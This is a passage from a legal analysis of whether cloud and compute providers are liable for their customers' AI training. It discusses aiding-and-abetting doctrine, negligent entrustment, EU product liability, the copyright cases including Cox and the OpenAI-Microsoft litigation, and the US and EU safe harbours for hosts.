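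The Court unanimously rejected the family's claim. It accepted that the first two elements were present but found that the companies had not knowingly and substantially assisted the nightclub attack. The companies had treated ISIS like any other user, and the family did not allege that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack. The family mostly complained that the companies had failed to act, but could identify no duty to cut off customers after discovering illegal use. The Court added that even if such a duty existed, the companies' inaction was too distant from the attack for a breach to count as substantial assistance. It also worried that the family's theory would make any communications provider liable merely for knowing that wrongdoers used its service and failing to stop them.

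A claim over the short rental would almost certainly fail this test. The provider's help was small, brief and the same as it gave everyone, and it had no idea what the customer was doing. The dedicated cluster is a closer case, since the assistance is enormous, lasts for months and comes from a part-owner. The Supreme Court noted that courts often let stronger proof of assistance make up for weaker proof of knowledge, and vice versa. But the provider would still need to have consciously taken part in a particular wrong. Building a cluster for a developer that later tests its model carelessly doesn't seem to meet that requirement, unless the provider knew about the carelessness and helped anyway. Sharing in the profits wouldn't be enough by itself either. The plaintiffs alleged that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS, and the claim failed partly because they didn't say how much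 money was involved.

*Taamneh* may not settle every case about supplier liability. Justice Jackson joined the opinion on the understanding that it was "narrow in important respects", according to the law firm Akerman. But the Court took a similar approach two years later in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), which involved physical goods and a longer supply chain.

Mexico sued American gun companies over weapons that traffickers bought in the United States and supplied to drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun companies from most lawsuits over criminal misuse of their products, with an exception for companies that knowingly break a law on the sale or marketing of guns and cause the harm by doing so. Mexico argued that the exception applied because the manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers. It said the manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling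 to traffickers, declined to impose controls such as a ban on bulk sales, and designed and marketed some guns to appeal to cartels.

The Court unanimously ruled for the companies. Mexico hadn't identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had assisted, and the manufacturers mostly sold to distributors, without dealing directly with the suspect shops. The Court saw the lack of stricter controls as a failure to act, as in *Taamneh*. It also gave little weight to the design and marketing, because lawful buyers like the same guns. A company that sells a lawful product on ordinary terms doesn't become an accomplice just because it knows some buyers will misuse it.

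This is reassuring for a cloud that sells through resellers, but less so if the cloud knew that a particular reseller's customers were making illegal models and offered the reseller extra capacity for that purpose. In *Direct Sales* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug company that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than a legitimate practice could use, and had encouraged the large orders. Unlike a large order for morphine, a large order for computing power is not suspicious in itself, so evidence of purpose would have to come from elsewhere, such as emails or a proposal.

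### Negligent entrustment and causation

A careless supplier can be liable without being an accomplice. Under the doctrine of negligent entrustment, someone can be liable for injuries that result from handing a thing to a person they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. Lending a car to a drunk friend is the classic example. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court allowed a claim against a shop that had sold a rifle to a drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend.

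The doctrine fits compute imperfectly because it developed around physical objects and physical injuries, while a cloud customer gets remote access to machines that stay in the provider's building. A related rule in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US common law, seems a better fit. Under that rule, a person who controls a thing is negligent if they let someone use it despite having reason to know that the user is likely to endanger others. Under either rule, the plaintiff needs evidence about the particular customer. General knowledge that some people fine-tune models to make intimate images isn't enough. If a customer had described such a plan in a support ticket and the provider had kept serving him, the provider would have had the necessary warning, but the victims might still struggle because negligence law compensates emotional harm much less readily than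 physical injury.

The plaintiff must also prove both factual and proximate causation. Factual causation means that the harm wouldn't have happened without the defendant's carelessness. A provider that rented out eight chips will say that the customer would have rented them elsewhere, but this argument is weaker for a cluster of 30,000 chips. Proximate cause limits liability to harms connected closely enough to the carelessness. A later deliberate act by someone else can break that connection, and lawyers then call it a superseding cause.

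The developer's decision to release a model is a strong candidate for the legal cause of any harm that follows. Before the harm occurs, the developer finishes and tests the model, learns what it can do and decides whether to release it. It has information the provider lacks and is free to keep the model private. If it releases the model despite alarming test results, a court could reasonably treat that decision, rather than the supply of chips, as the legal cause of the resulting harm.

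However, an intervening act doesn't always break the chain of causation. If supplying a customer was careless because he might do exactly what he then did, his act doesn't relieve the supplier of liability. Someone who lends a car to a drunk, for example, can't escape liability by blaming the drunk's driving. So in the short rental with the incriminating support ticket, the customer's release of the model would not protect the provider. A provider that had negotiated control over the timing of a release, as in one partnership that FTC staff examined, would also have trouble calling the release an independent decision.

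The donor of the research grant may have known from the proposal that the group would publish the weights, but strangers later misused them. The donor's liability would probably depend on whether the proposal made that kind of misuse an obvious danger. *Smith & Wesson* doesn't settle how long such a causal chain can be, because the Court decided the case on aiding and abetting and didn't decide proximate cause.

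### Can European product liability reach compute?

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The Directive counts software as a product, including AI systems and software used through the cloud. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data that wasn't for professional use.

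The maker of a defective component is also liable if the product's manufacturer integrated the component into the product or connected it, and the component made the product defective. A component can be a "related service", meaning a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions, such as the live traffic data in a navigation system.

Computing power for training doesn't seem to meet this definition. A finished model keeps working if the cluster that trained it shuts down, so it doesn't depend on the cluster as a service. The cluster also isn't part of the model in the way a software library might be. The Directive doesn't apply to services in general, and a provider whose chips worked correctly hasn't supplied anything defective, even if the customer used them to make something dangerous.

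The answer is less clear for hosting. If a home robot sends its camera images to a model in a data centre and can't move safely without the reply, hosting the model could count as a related service. The host might then be liable if a fault in the hosting made the robot injure someone. The host could compare itself to an internet access provider, which the Directive's preamble excludes from related services, but running the model involves it more closely in the robot's behaviour than only carrying the signal would. A provider that puts its own brand on a developer's model faces a greater risk of liability, because the Directive treats a company as the manufacturer if it presents itself as the manufacturer.

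The Directive may not cover the research grant, because it exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Whether published weights qualify for the exemption may depend on the licence and on how much of the code the group publishes with them. In the short rental, victims could claim for psychological harm only if it was medically recognised, and a more basic obstacle is that the provider made no defective product. Negligence claims under national law remain possible alongside the Directive.

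### Criteria for comparing rules

The economic arguments and the cases suggest five criteria for judging any rule for compute providers.

Courts give the most weight to what a supplier knew, and they should also count what it took care not to find out. Lichtman and Posner argue that courts should be suspicious of a supplier that has made itself unable to detect wrongdoing. They cite a 2003 ruling that a file-sharing service couldn't escape liability by using encryption to avoid learning what its users copied. That reasoning carries less weight when a cloud provider sells encryption mainly to protect honest customers' data.

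A supplier's ability to prevent harm depends on the customer's alternatives as well as on the supplier's power to cut off service. Huang argues in a University of Chicago dissertation that competition can lead gatekeepers to check more than is useful. In Huang's account, each gatekeeper gains by being slightly stricter than its rivals, because wrongdoers then go elsewhere, and the rivals respond by becoming stricter too.

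The cost of checking a customer has to be proportionate to the sale. The short rental brings in about $1,500 at $2 per chip-hour, which is less than the $2,000 review from the worked example. The provider might be able to afford an automated identity check, but would learn much less from it about the customer's plans.

The argument for holding the provider liable is weak if the developer is solvent and within reach of the courts. It is stronger if the developer is anonymous, bankrupt, or able to cause more harm than it could pay for.

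Harm to lawful users is the hardest to measure, since nobody keeps a record of useful models that were never trained. Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, points out that this harm can be worse than a general rise in prices, because higher prices may drive away only the law-abiding clients and leave the gatekeeper with the wrongdoers. Even Lichtman and Posner wouldn't make telephone companies liable for crank calls, because the monitoring would invade privacy and interfere with too many legitimate calls. But a supplier's prediction of such harm isn't proof of it. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, challenge the economic case for the immunity of online platforms. They trace that case to early fears that liability would discourage innovation and to speculation that platforms would police themselves anyway.

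## Is a provider liable when a customer trains on copyrighted works?

Copyright cases are the closest US courts have come to deciding whether a compute provider is liable for a customer's training. Training a language model involves a lot of copying. The developer downloads books and articles, stores them, converts them into numbers and runs them through the model, often without the authors' permission. Much of this happens on someone else's machines. Authors and newspapers have sued Microsoft as well as OpenAI, partly because Microsoft built the supercomputers on which OpenAI trained its models.

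### Direct and secondary infringement

US law gives a copyright owner the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute the work, among other things. Anyone who does one of these things without permission or a legal excuse directly infringes the copyright, even if they didn't know about it. The owner doesn't have to prove a financial loss. As the Congressional Research Service explains, a court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

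A compute provider isn't usually a direct infringer just because it stores a customer's copies. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a cable company let customers record television programmes on its servers, and the federal appeals court for New York held that the customer who pressed the button made the copy. A customer who starts a training job on rented chips seems to be in the same position. The provider would lose this protection if its own staff did the copying or gave the customer infringing files.

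Otherwise the copyright owner has to rely on secondary liability, which can be contributory or vicarious. Contributory infringement means intentionally bringing about someone else's infringement. Vicarious infringement means profiting directly from someone else's infringement while having the right and ability to stop it. Vicarious liability doesn't require knowledge of the particular infringement, and courts have used it against the owners of entertainment venues where musicians played songs without permission.

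Both forms of secondary liability require that somebody has infringed directly. The provider is therefore not secondarily liable if the customer trained on works in the public domain, had a licence, or can rely on fair use (the US exception for certain unlicensed uses). This is why much of the Microsoft litigation concerns what OpenAI did with the books, even where the claim is against Microsoft.

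### From video recorders to *Cox*

The leading case on suppliers is *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), in which film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because some buyers used it to infringe copyright. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony, five to four. It borrowed a rule from patent law and held that a seller isn't liable for its customers' infringement if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The main noninfringing use was recording a broadcast to watch later, which the Court held to be fair use. Sony's victory therefore depended on a ruling that its customers' use was fair, and a compute provider's defense might depend on a similar ruling about training.

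*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) limited that protection. Grokster distributed software that let people exchange files directly, mostly copyrighted music and films. The software had lawful uses, but Grokster had marketed it to former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that courts had shut down. The Court held that a company that takes active steps to encourage infringement is liable for inducing it. The Court also considered Grokster's failure to develop filters, but said that such a failure couldn't establish liability without other evidence of intent, which matters for a provider that declines to monitor its customers.

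Lower courts also recognised a broader route, material contribution, under which a supplier was liable if it knew about an infringement and gave substantial help. Of the three routes, this posed the greatest risk to compute providers, because chips plainly help a developer to train, and a letter from a publisher naming the customer might have been enough to establish knowledge.

The Supreme Court ruled out that basis for liability on 25 March 2026 in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox, an internet service provider, over subscribers who shared songs illegally. They relied on more than 163,000 infringement notices from a monitoring firm, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). They argued that Cox kept repeat infringers online for their subscription fees while disconnecting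 people who didn't pay. In 2019 a jury found Cox liable for the copying of more than 10,000 works and awarded $1 billion, or almost $100,000 per work, according to Stohr's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*. An appeals court threw out the damages and the finding of vicarious infringement but upheld the finding of contributory infringement.

All nine justices agreed that Cox wasn't contributorily liable. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, said that a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A plaintiff can prove that intent by showing inducement, where the provider "actively encourages infringement through specific acts", or tailoring, where the service has no substantial or commercially significant use except infringement. Knowing that a customer will infringe isn't enough, even if the provider does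 too little to stop it.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox lacked the necessary intent but objected to the majority's new rule. She pointed out that *Sony* and *Grokster* had left room for other common-law theories, such as aiding and abetting, and that the majority had ruled them out without a meaningful explanation. She also thought the decision would leave internet providers with little reason to meet the conditions of their statutory safe harbour. She noted that, under the majority's rule, a provider would escape liability even if a customer told it that they planned to pirate.

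In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, Cotropia and Gibson (2026) accept that consequence but still defend the decision. They say the same is true of the power company and of a shop that sells network cables, and that any other line would be impossible to administer. They concede that the majority "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'".

Their reply is persuasive for an internet provider with millions of subscribers, but less so for a supplier of reserved clusters. A supplier of 30,000 chips negotiates with one customer for weeks or months. If the customer says during the talks that it will train on a pirate library, it wouldn't be hard for a court to administer a rule requiring the supplier to refuse. Under *Cox*, the supplier can apparently build the cluster anyway, as long as it doesn't encourage the piracy and the cluster has other uses.

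### Older rulings against web hosts

*Cox* affects parts of several older decisions about companies that rent out servers or connections. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), organisations holding Scientology copyrights sued Netcom, an access provider, because it wouldn't cut off a critic who had posted their texts. According to the opinion on Digital Law Online, the critic connected through a small bulletin board, and Netcom said that removing him would mean removing the board's hundreds of other users. A cloud provider would have the same problem if it had to cut off one of a reseller's customers.

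The court held that Netcom was neither directly liable, because its machines copied messages automatically, nor vicariously liable, because it charged a fixed fee. But it left open whether Netcom was contributorily liable for failing to take simple measures after learning of the infringement. *Cox* rules out only that contributory liability, so the other two holdings, which both favour providers, still stand.

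*Louis Vuitton v. Akanoc Solutions* (2011) is closer to compute rental. Akanoc rented servers to websites that sold counterfeit handbags, and ignored Louis Vuitton's complaints. An appeals court in California upheld findings of contributory copyright and trademark infringement. The copyright finding relied on material contribution, so a plaintiff could no longer win on that basis after *Cox*. The trademark finding relied on a separate rule that a supplier is liable if it keeps serving a customer it knows to be infringing. *Cox* was about copyright and didn't overrule that rule, although Cotropia and Gibson expect some uncertainty in other areas of intellectual property. For now, a host that ignores a specific complaint may face more legal risk if the complaint is about trademark than if it is about copyright.

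Decisions that relied on inducement or vicarious liability, including the vicarious part of the case against Napster, also remain good law. The law is less settled for companies that host infringing material. Before *Cox*, a platform risked liability if it ignored notice of a specific infringing file. Cotropia and Gibson expect platforms to argue now that they lacked intent even after such notice. A cloud provider running a model that reproduces whole pages of novels would face that question directly, while one that only supplied chips for training could rely on *Cox* with more confidence.

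### The claims against Microsoft

In April 2025 a federal panel combined a dozen copyright suits over OpenAI's models and sent them to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The plaintiffs include newspapers such as the New York Times and the Daily News, as well as book authors and the Authors Guild.

The two sides agree on much of Microsoft's role. In its motion on fair use, Microsoft (2026) says that OpenAI had the engineers and could collect the data, but lacked the computing power to train larger models. Microsoft supplied that power and a great deal of capital from 2019. *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (Authors Guild, 2026) puts the total investment at $13 billion under three agreements, signed in 2019, 2021 and 2023. The plaintiffs allege that Microsoft contributed to OpenAI's infringement by investing this money and by "designing, creating, and maintaining the bespoke supercomputing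 system" on which OpenAI copied their books. They also allege that Microsoft knew, or had reason to know, what OpenAI was copying.

In 2025, before *Cox*, Judge Stein refused to dismiss the newspapers' contributory infringement claims, which relied on material contribution. After the Supreme Court rejected that theory, the newspapers tried to replace it. In *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (The New York Times, 2026), filed on 25 June, the newspaper asked to allege that Microsoft had induced OpenAI's infringement and had given it services tailored to infringement. It said the "principal object" of these services was to download copyrighted works. Redactions hide most of the details, but the news publishers' later filings may indicate what they are. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy*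 (2026), the publishers allege that Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy of Bing's search index and secretly ran a crawler (a program that collects web pages) for OpenAI.

Judge Stein refused the request on 6 August. The extracts in *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) show that he found no good cause for adding the theories so late. He reasoned that the plaintiffs could have alleged inducement and tailoring before *Cox*, and that letting them switch now would mean reopening the collection of evidence about Microsoft's intent and services. He didn't decide whether the new theories had merit. The Times and the Daily News then dropped their remaining contributory claims against Microsoft.

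Another publisher, Ziff Davis, also gave up its contributory claim, but Judge Stein dismissed the part concerning newer models, including GPT-5, without prejudice, so Ziff Davis may bring that part again. Anyone who sues a provider from now on can allege inducement or tailoring from the start.

### Tailored to training or to infringement?

The authors didn't ask to amend their complaint. In a motion of 4 September, Microsoft (2026) asked Judge Stein to dismiss their contributory infringement claim, arguing that *Cox* had ruled out material contribution as a basis for liability and that the claim alleged nothing else.

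Microsoft argues that customising a product for a customer isn't what the Supreme Court meant by tailoring, which requires that the product be good for nothing substantial except infringement. It adds that the authors allege only that Microsoft designed the supercomputer to train OpenAI's models, not that all training infringes. The authors say that OpenAI could have trained on public domain or licensed works, and Microsoft points out that OpenAI could have done so on the same machine.

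By Microsoft's account, the authors suing it argue that calling the supercomputer "bespoke", "specialized" and "tailored" is enough to allege a service tailored to infringement. In their own September brief, the authors say that the contributory claim depends on disputed facts and shouldn't be decided without a trial. They argued again in October that Microsoft was contributorily liable, according to PayAuthors' *Authors ask the court to deny Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

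Microsoft seems to have the better argument. The test is what a service is capable of, and a cluster of chips can train on any text. The authors could perhaps define the service more narrowly, as the particular system that stored and processed the pirated books, but general-purpose storage has lawful uses too. They could also argue that every training run on unlicensed books infringes, so a machine built for OpenAI's training was built to infringe. Even then, they would have to explain why the possibility of licensed training doesn't count.

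Inducement seems more promising against a close partner, because it depends on what the supplier's employees said and did. Microsoft says the authors don't allege any inducement. Their complaint describes investment, computing capacity, testing, maintenance and engineering support, some of it provided after Microsoft allegedly knew about the copyrighted books, but it doesn't describe anyone at Microsoft urging OpenAI to infringe. The case for inducement would be much stronger if a Microsoft engineer had recommended a pirate library as a source of training data.

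Coverage of the litigation up to late November 2026 reports no ruling on Microsoft's motion to dismiss.

### Supplying the dataset as well

*Nazemian v. Nvidia*, a case in a federal court in California, includes claims that Nvidia helped customers obtain copyrighted training data. The novelist Abdi Nazemian and other authors first sued over Nvidia's own language models, which they said it had trained on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. In an amended complaint, they also alleged that Nvidia gave customers scripts that automatically downloaded and prepared the Pile, a large public dataset that included Books3.

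The tailoring argument is still difficult, because Books3 made up only about an eighth of the Pile by size. The other 21 sources included Wikipedia, patents and court opinions. A script that fetched the whole Pile therefore has a good deal of lawful use, while one that fetched Books3 alone would have almost none, unless training on it turned out to be fair use.

Inducement fits the alleged facts better, because writing a script to download a dataset, giving it to customers and explaining how to run it are specific steps to get them to copy that dataset. The authors would still need to prove that Nvidia meant to promote infringement and that at least one customer infringed by running the script.

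These allegations are more worrying for cloud providers than those about the supercomputer, because cloud providers often supply more than chips. They publish tutorials, offer ready-made software environments and keep copies of popular datasets close to their machines to save customers time. A provider can probably sell chips to a developer that trains on pirated books without becoming a contributory infringer. It takes a much greater risk if it recommends the books, and it may be a direct infringer if it stores and distributes them itself.

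The authors suing in New York make a direct claim of this sort against Microsoft too. They say that Microsoft distributed copies of their books to OpenAI in return for something of value, and that a court should judge this separately from the training. *Cox* does not protect against such a claim, because that decision concerns only liability for what someone else did.

### Control and profit

*Cox* also did not address vicarious liability, because the Supreme Court declined to hear Sony's appeal on that issue. Copyright owners who can't prove inducement therefore have good reason to argue that the provider had control over the infringement and profited from it.

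The argument about control is stronger than it looks for an ordinary rental. A New York decision treated the ability to block infringers from a service "for any reason whatsoever" as evidence of the right and ability to supervise them. Nearly every cloud provider can suspend an account, so nearly all would have some control by that standard. A provider could reply that it can't supervise copying it can't see, particularly when the customer encrypts its data. An appeals court in California accepted a similar argument in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), finding that Google had no practical ability to police infringement on other people's websites.

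The claim against an ordinary cloud provider is more likely to fail on the requirement that the provider profit directly from the infringement. The appeals court in *Cox* held that an internet provider charging a flat monthly fee didn't meet this requirement, since subscribers paid the same whatever they did online. Cloud providers can't rely on quite the same reasoning, because they charge by the chip-hour and a customer who trains on more text pays more.

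The amount is easy to estimate. Training takes roughly six operations for each of a model's weights and each token, a token being a word or part of one. Books3 is about 100 gigabytes of text, or some 25 billion tokens, so adding it to the training data of a model with seven billion weights takes

6 × 7 billion × 25 billion ≈ 10^21 FLOP

That is about as much computation as the short rental, so it would bring the provider roughly $1,500. But the provider would earn the same if the customer added 25 billion tokens of licensed text, because its income comes from the training whether or not the training infringes. The paper cites an appeals court decision that a rise in customers due to infringement counts as a direct financial interest. A cloud that advertised its indifference to copyright complaints might meet that test, but one with ordinary customers and prices probably wouldn't.

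In the short rental, the customer may well have infringed copyright by copying photographs to make the intimate images. If the photographs were selfies, the people in them probably own the copyright and could sue the customer. But they would have little chance against the provider, which didn't encourage the copying, rented out chips that have many other uses, and made no more money than it would have from the furniture catalogue.

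A provider that invests in its customer is more exposed to liability. The authors say Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI gave Microsoft the right to supervise and a direct financial interest, though redactions again hide the terms they rely on. According to PayAuthors' *Microsoft asks the court to deny the authors summary judgment* (2026), Microsoft replies that it downloaded nothing itself and that OpenAI used books from pirate libraries only for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, before Microsoft obtained a contractual right to demand retraining. OpenAI released those models in 2020 and 2022, between the first agreement and the last. The dispute over control may therefore depend on which powers each agreement gave Microsoft.

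Whether an investment counts as a direct financial interest is also uncertain. Books may have improved the models, and better models made OpenAI more valuable, but if that were enough, every shareholder in an infringing company would satisfy half the test. A share of the revenue from the infringing model, or the right to sell it, would be a more direct benefit. Microsoft sells products that run on OpenAI's models, so the authors have more evidence of a direct financial interest than they would against the provider in the dedicated cluster case, which owns a stake and charges rent.

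The donor in the research grant earns nothing, so a vicarious claim should fail however closely the donor supervises the project. A commercial cloud that gives away credits to attract future customers has a less certain defence, but hoping for later business is hardly profiting directly from infringement. If the proposal named a pirated dataset, the donor would know about the infringement in advance, but under *Cox* knowledge alone is not enough for liability. The donor would face a real risk of liability for inducement if it had suggested the dataset in its call for proposals.

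Vicarious liability can discourage providers from overseeing developers. A right to inspect a developer's training data, or to demand that it retrain a model, would help an investing provider prevent many kinds of harm, but it is also evidence of control. A cautious lawyer might advise the provider not to ask for such rights, particularly given a decision, cited by the authors, that a company with the power to block infringers must use it to the fullest extent to escape liability. Courts could reduce this problem by strictly requiring a direct profit from the infringement, so that oversight alone never made a provider liable.

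### If training is fair use

These secondary claims all fail if the customer's copying was lawful. US courts decide whether a use is fair by considering its purpose, the nature of the work, how much the user copied and the effect on the market for the work. Two federal judges in California ruled on the training of language models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but only because the authors who sued had presented too little evidence of market harm. He thought that authors with better evidence might often win.

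The judges disagreed about downloads from pirate sites. Judge Alsup considered them "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even if the developer used the copies for training straight away, while Judge Chhabria treated Meta's downloading as part of the training. The appeals court above both judges hasn't settled the question, and Copyhype (2026) reports that Judge Chhabria refused in July to let the *Kadrey* authors appeal on it early.

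In New York, Microsoft argues that training is fair use as a matter of law and that this defeats every claim against it. The authors suing it want Judge Stein to consider separately the downloading, the training and the exchange of copies between the companies. In their October brief, they also cite the 29 September ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* by a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, though its decisions don't bind a judge in Manhattan.

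The sides also disagree about the evidence of harm. According to Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026), the authors' expert obtained 437 word-for-word passages from 43 of 212 books. Microsoft responds that logs from its Copilot assistant contained no such passages for 202 titles, and that print sales of 125 of the books fell more slowly after ChatGPT appeared than before. An expert trying to extract text will naturally find more than ordinary users do, and the slower decline doesn't rule out that sales would have been higher without AI.

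How much a provider has at stake depends on its own role as well as on the ruling about its customer:

| Ruling on the customer | Provider that only rented out chips | Provider with control and a direct profit | Provider that handed over the books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading and training are both fair use | Not liable | Not liable for the customer's acts | Possibly liable for its own distribution |
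| Only training is fair use | Not liable, unless it encouraged the downloads | Possibly liable for the downloads | Possibly liable for its own distribution and the downloads |
| Neither is fair use | Not liable, unless it encouraged the copying | Possibly liable for the downloads and the training | Possibly liable for all of it |

A developer may download the books it trains on long before it rents a cluster, and may do so on its own computers. If only the downloads infringed copyright, a provider it hired later would have had no control over the infringement.

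Judge Stein hadn't decided the fair-use motions or the authors' vicarious liability claim by late November. He accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*), and Microsoft filed further arguments on 23 November as the written stage ended.

A provider found vicariously liable could owe a great deal, because a court can make it pay the same award as the direct infringer. The authors' motion covers 194 books, for which statutory damages could range from $145,500 to $29.1 million. A class of all affected authors could be thousands of times larger. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. A large cloud company could afford that, but a small provider that had accepted shares in a start-up instead of rent probably could not.

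## Do the safe harbours for internet hosts cover compute?

The main legal protections for internet intermediaries were written between 1996 and 2000, when a typical intermediary carried messages or stored other people's web pages. A compute provider also stores files, but its main business is running its customers' programs, and the protections may not extend to that. However, a provider that falls outside a safe harbour isn't automatically liable, and can still win under the ordinary rules, as Cox did.

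### Section 512 and copyright

Section 512 of U.S. copyright law, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, protects service providers from paying damages for infringement that arises when they carry data across a network, cache it, store it for users or link to it. A provider has to qualify separately for each of these four activities. A cloud company easily counts as a service provider, because the definition includes any provider of online services.

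The protection most relevant to compute is the one for storage, which covers infringement "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user". If a developer uploads pirated books to a rented disk, the provider can invoke it against a claim about those stored copies. Training makes further copies as the chips read the books to adjust the model's weights. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), an appeals court extended the protection to converting uploaded videos into other formats and playing them, but those steps, unlike training, give people access to what a user has stored.

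Section 512 probably covers the dataset on the provider's disk but not the training job. The phrase "an activity using the material" in the knowledge test is part of a condition for keeping the protection and doesn't widen what the protection covers, though a provider could argue that it shows Congress expected users to do things with their files.

The provider must name an agent to receive complaints, adopt a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, and accommodate standard technical measures for protecting copyrighted works. It must promptly remove material once it receives a valid notice, knows about the infringement, or knows about facts that make the infringement obvious. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls knowledge of such facts "red flag" knowledge, and notes that courts leave monitoring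 to copyright owners. A provider also loses protection if it can control the infringing activity and profits directly from it.

Universities get extra protection when a professor or graduate student they employ infringes copyright while doing research, because the university isn't automatically treated as knowing what the researcher knew. This could matter for a campus computing centre. The university must give its users accurate information about copyright, and it loses the protection after more than two valid complaints about the same person in three years.

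The procedure could be very expensive if a publisher used it against a dataset during a training run. A customer who disputes a notice can send a counter-notice, and the provider restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. If the 29,000-chip run had to stop for two weeks, the idle chips would cost about $19.5 million at $2 per chip-hour. A publisher that made an honest mistake would not have to pay for this damage, because complainants are liable only if they knowingly misrepresent that material is infringing.

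### Section 230 and other claims

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars anyone from treating the provider of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The definition includes any service that gives multiple users access to a server, so cloud services qualify. A provider's only duty towards customers under this section is to tell them that parental controls are commercially available.

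A provider keeps the protection even if it knows about the unlawful content. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an appeals court held that a company remained immune after a victim had told it about defamatory posts. But a provider loses the protection for information it helped create or develop. The section also doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions, certain sex-trafficking claims or intellectual property claims, so it doesn't protect Microsoft from the authors suing it.

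In the short rental, a victim would probably argue that the provider was careless in supplying chips to that customer. That claim wouldn't treat the provider as a publisher, because the alleged duty would be the same if the customer had never published anything on the provider's machines. A court used similar reasoning in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) to let parents sue over the design of a speed filter in a messaging app. The provider could reply that the images are information from someone else, but it would be seeking immunity for its own choice of customer.

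Section 230 protects a provider much more if it also hosts the images or the weights, because the victim's complaint is then about leaving someone else's material online. Even then, appeals courts disagree about whether the section's exception for intellectual property includes state laws against using a person's likeness commercially. The Take It Down Act of 2025 also requires certain platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, though it doesn't require them to remove a model that can make more of them.

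Running a finished model raises a different problem because the model generates its answers on request, and its developer has arguably helped to create them. A cloud provider that only supplies the chips for a customer's model has a better claim to immunity than the developer does, but the question is unsettled.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) has a broader safe harbour than either US law, because it applies to any type of liability for any type of illegal content. Articles 4 and 5 protect companies that transmit or cache information. Article 6 protects hosting, meaning the storage of information that a customer provides. The Act's preamble gives cloud computing as an example of hosting, and Ireland's media regulator also lists cloud service providers as hosts in Coimisiún na Meán's *Who does the DSA apply to?*

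This doesn't settle whether the protection extends to training. The preamble adds that a service's classification depends on its technical functions and that authorities should assess it case by case. Article 6 exempts a provider from liability only "for the information stored". A provider might argue that this covers training because storage and computation are parts of one cloud service. But if a customer takes a model away and causes harm with it elsewhere, a claim against the provider for supplying the chips isn't obviously about stored information.

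A host keeps its protection if it doesn't know about the illegal activity or content, or if it acts promptly once it does. To stay protected from damages claims, it must also act promptly once it knows of facts that make the illegality apparent, though knowing generally that some customers store illegal material doesn't trigger this requirement. A host also loses protection if the customer acts under its authority or control, or if it deliberately collaborates in something illegal. The provider in the dedicated cluster owns only a stake in the developer, which probably isn't control, but a right to direct the developer's work might be.

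Two other provisions suit compute providers. Article 8 prohibits governments from imposing a general duty to monitor, and Article 7 lets a provider investigate voluntarily, in good faith, without losing its protection for that reason alone. Article 7 is better designed than vicarious liability in US copyright law, under which a right to inspect a customer's data can be used as evidence against the provider. According to the preamble, offering encryption doesn't by itself amount to facilitating illegal activity.

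In return, hosts must give people an easy way to report illegal content, explain removals to the customers affected, and inform the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A donor of research credits may have neither these duties nor the protection, because the Act covers services "normally provided for remuneration". A cloud company's free credits would probably still count, since it normally charges for the same service. It is less clear whether a charity that only gives computing time away would be covered.

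| Law | Protected activity | What ends protection | Does it cover a training job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 512(c) | Storing users' files, against copyright claims | Knowledge or valid notice without prompt removal; control with direct profit | Probably only the stored files |
| Section 230 | Publishing other people's information, against most civil claims | Helping to create the information | Not against a claim about supplying chips |
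| Digital Services Act, Article 6 | Storing customers' information, against any illegal content claim | Knowledge without prompt action; authority or control over the customer | Storage yes, computation uncertain |

### Does a model contain copies?

A website that receives a copyright notice about model weights can easily remove them, since they are files at a specific URL. It is harder to tell whether the weights infringe copyright. A book on a server is clearly a copy of the book, but in November 2025 two European courts disagreed about whether a model contains copies of its training data.

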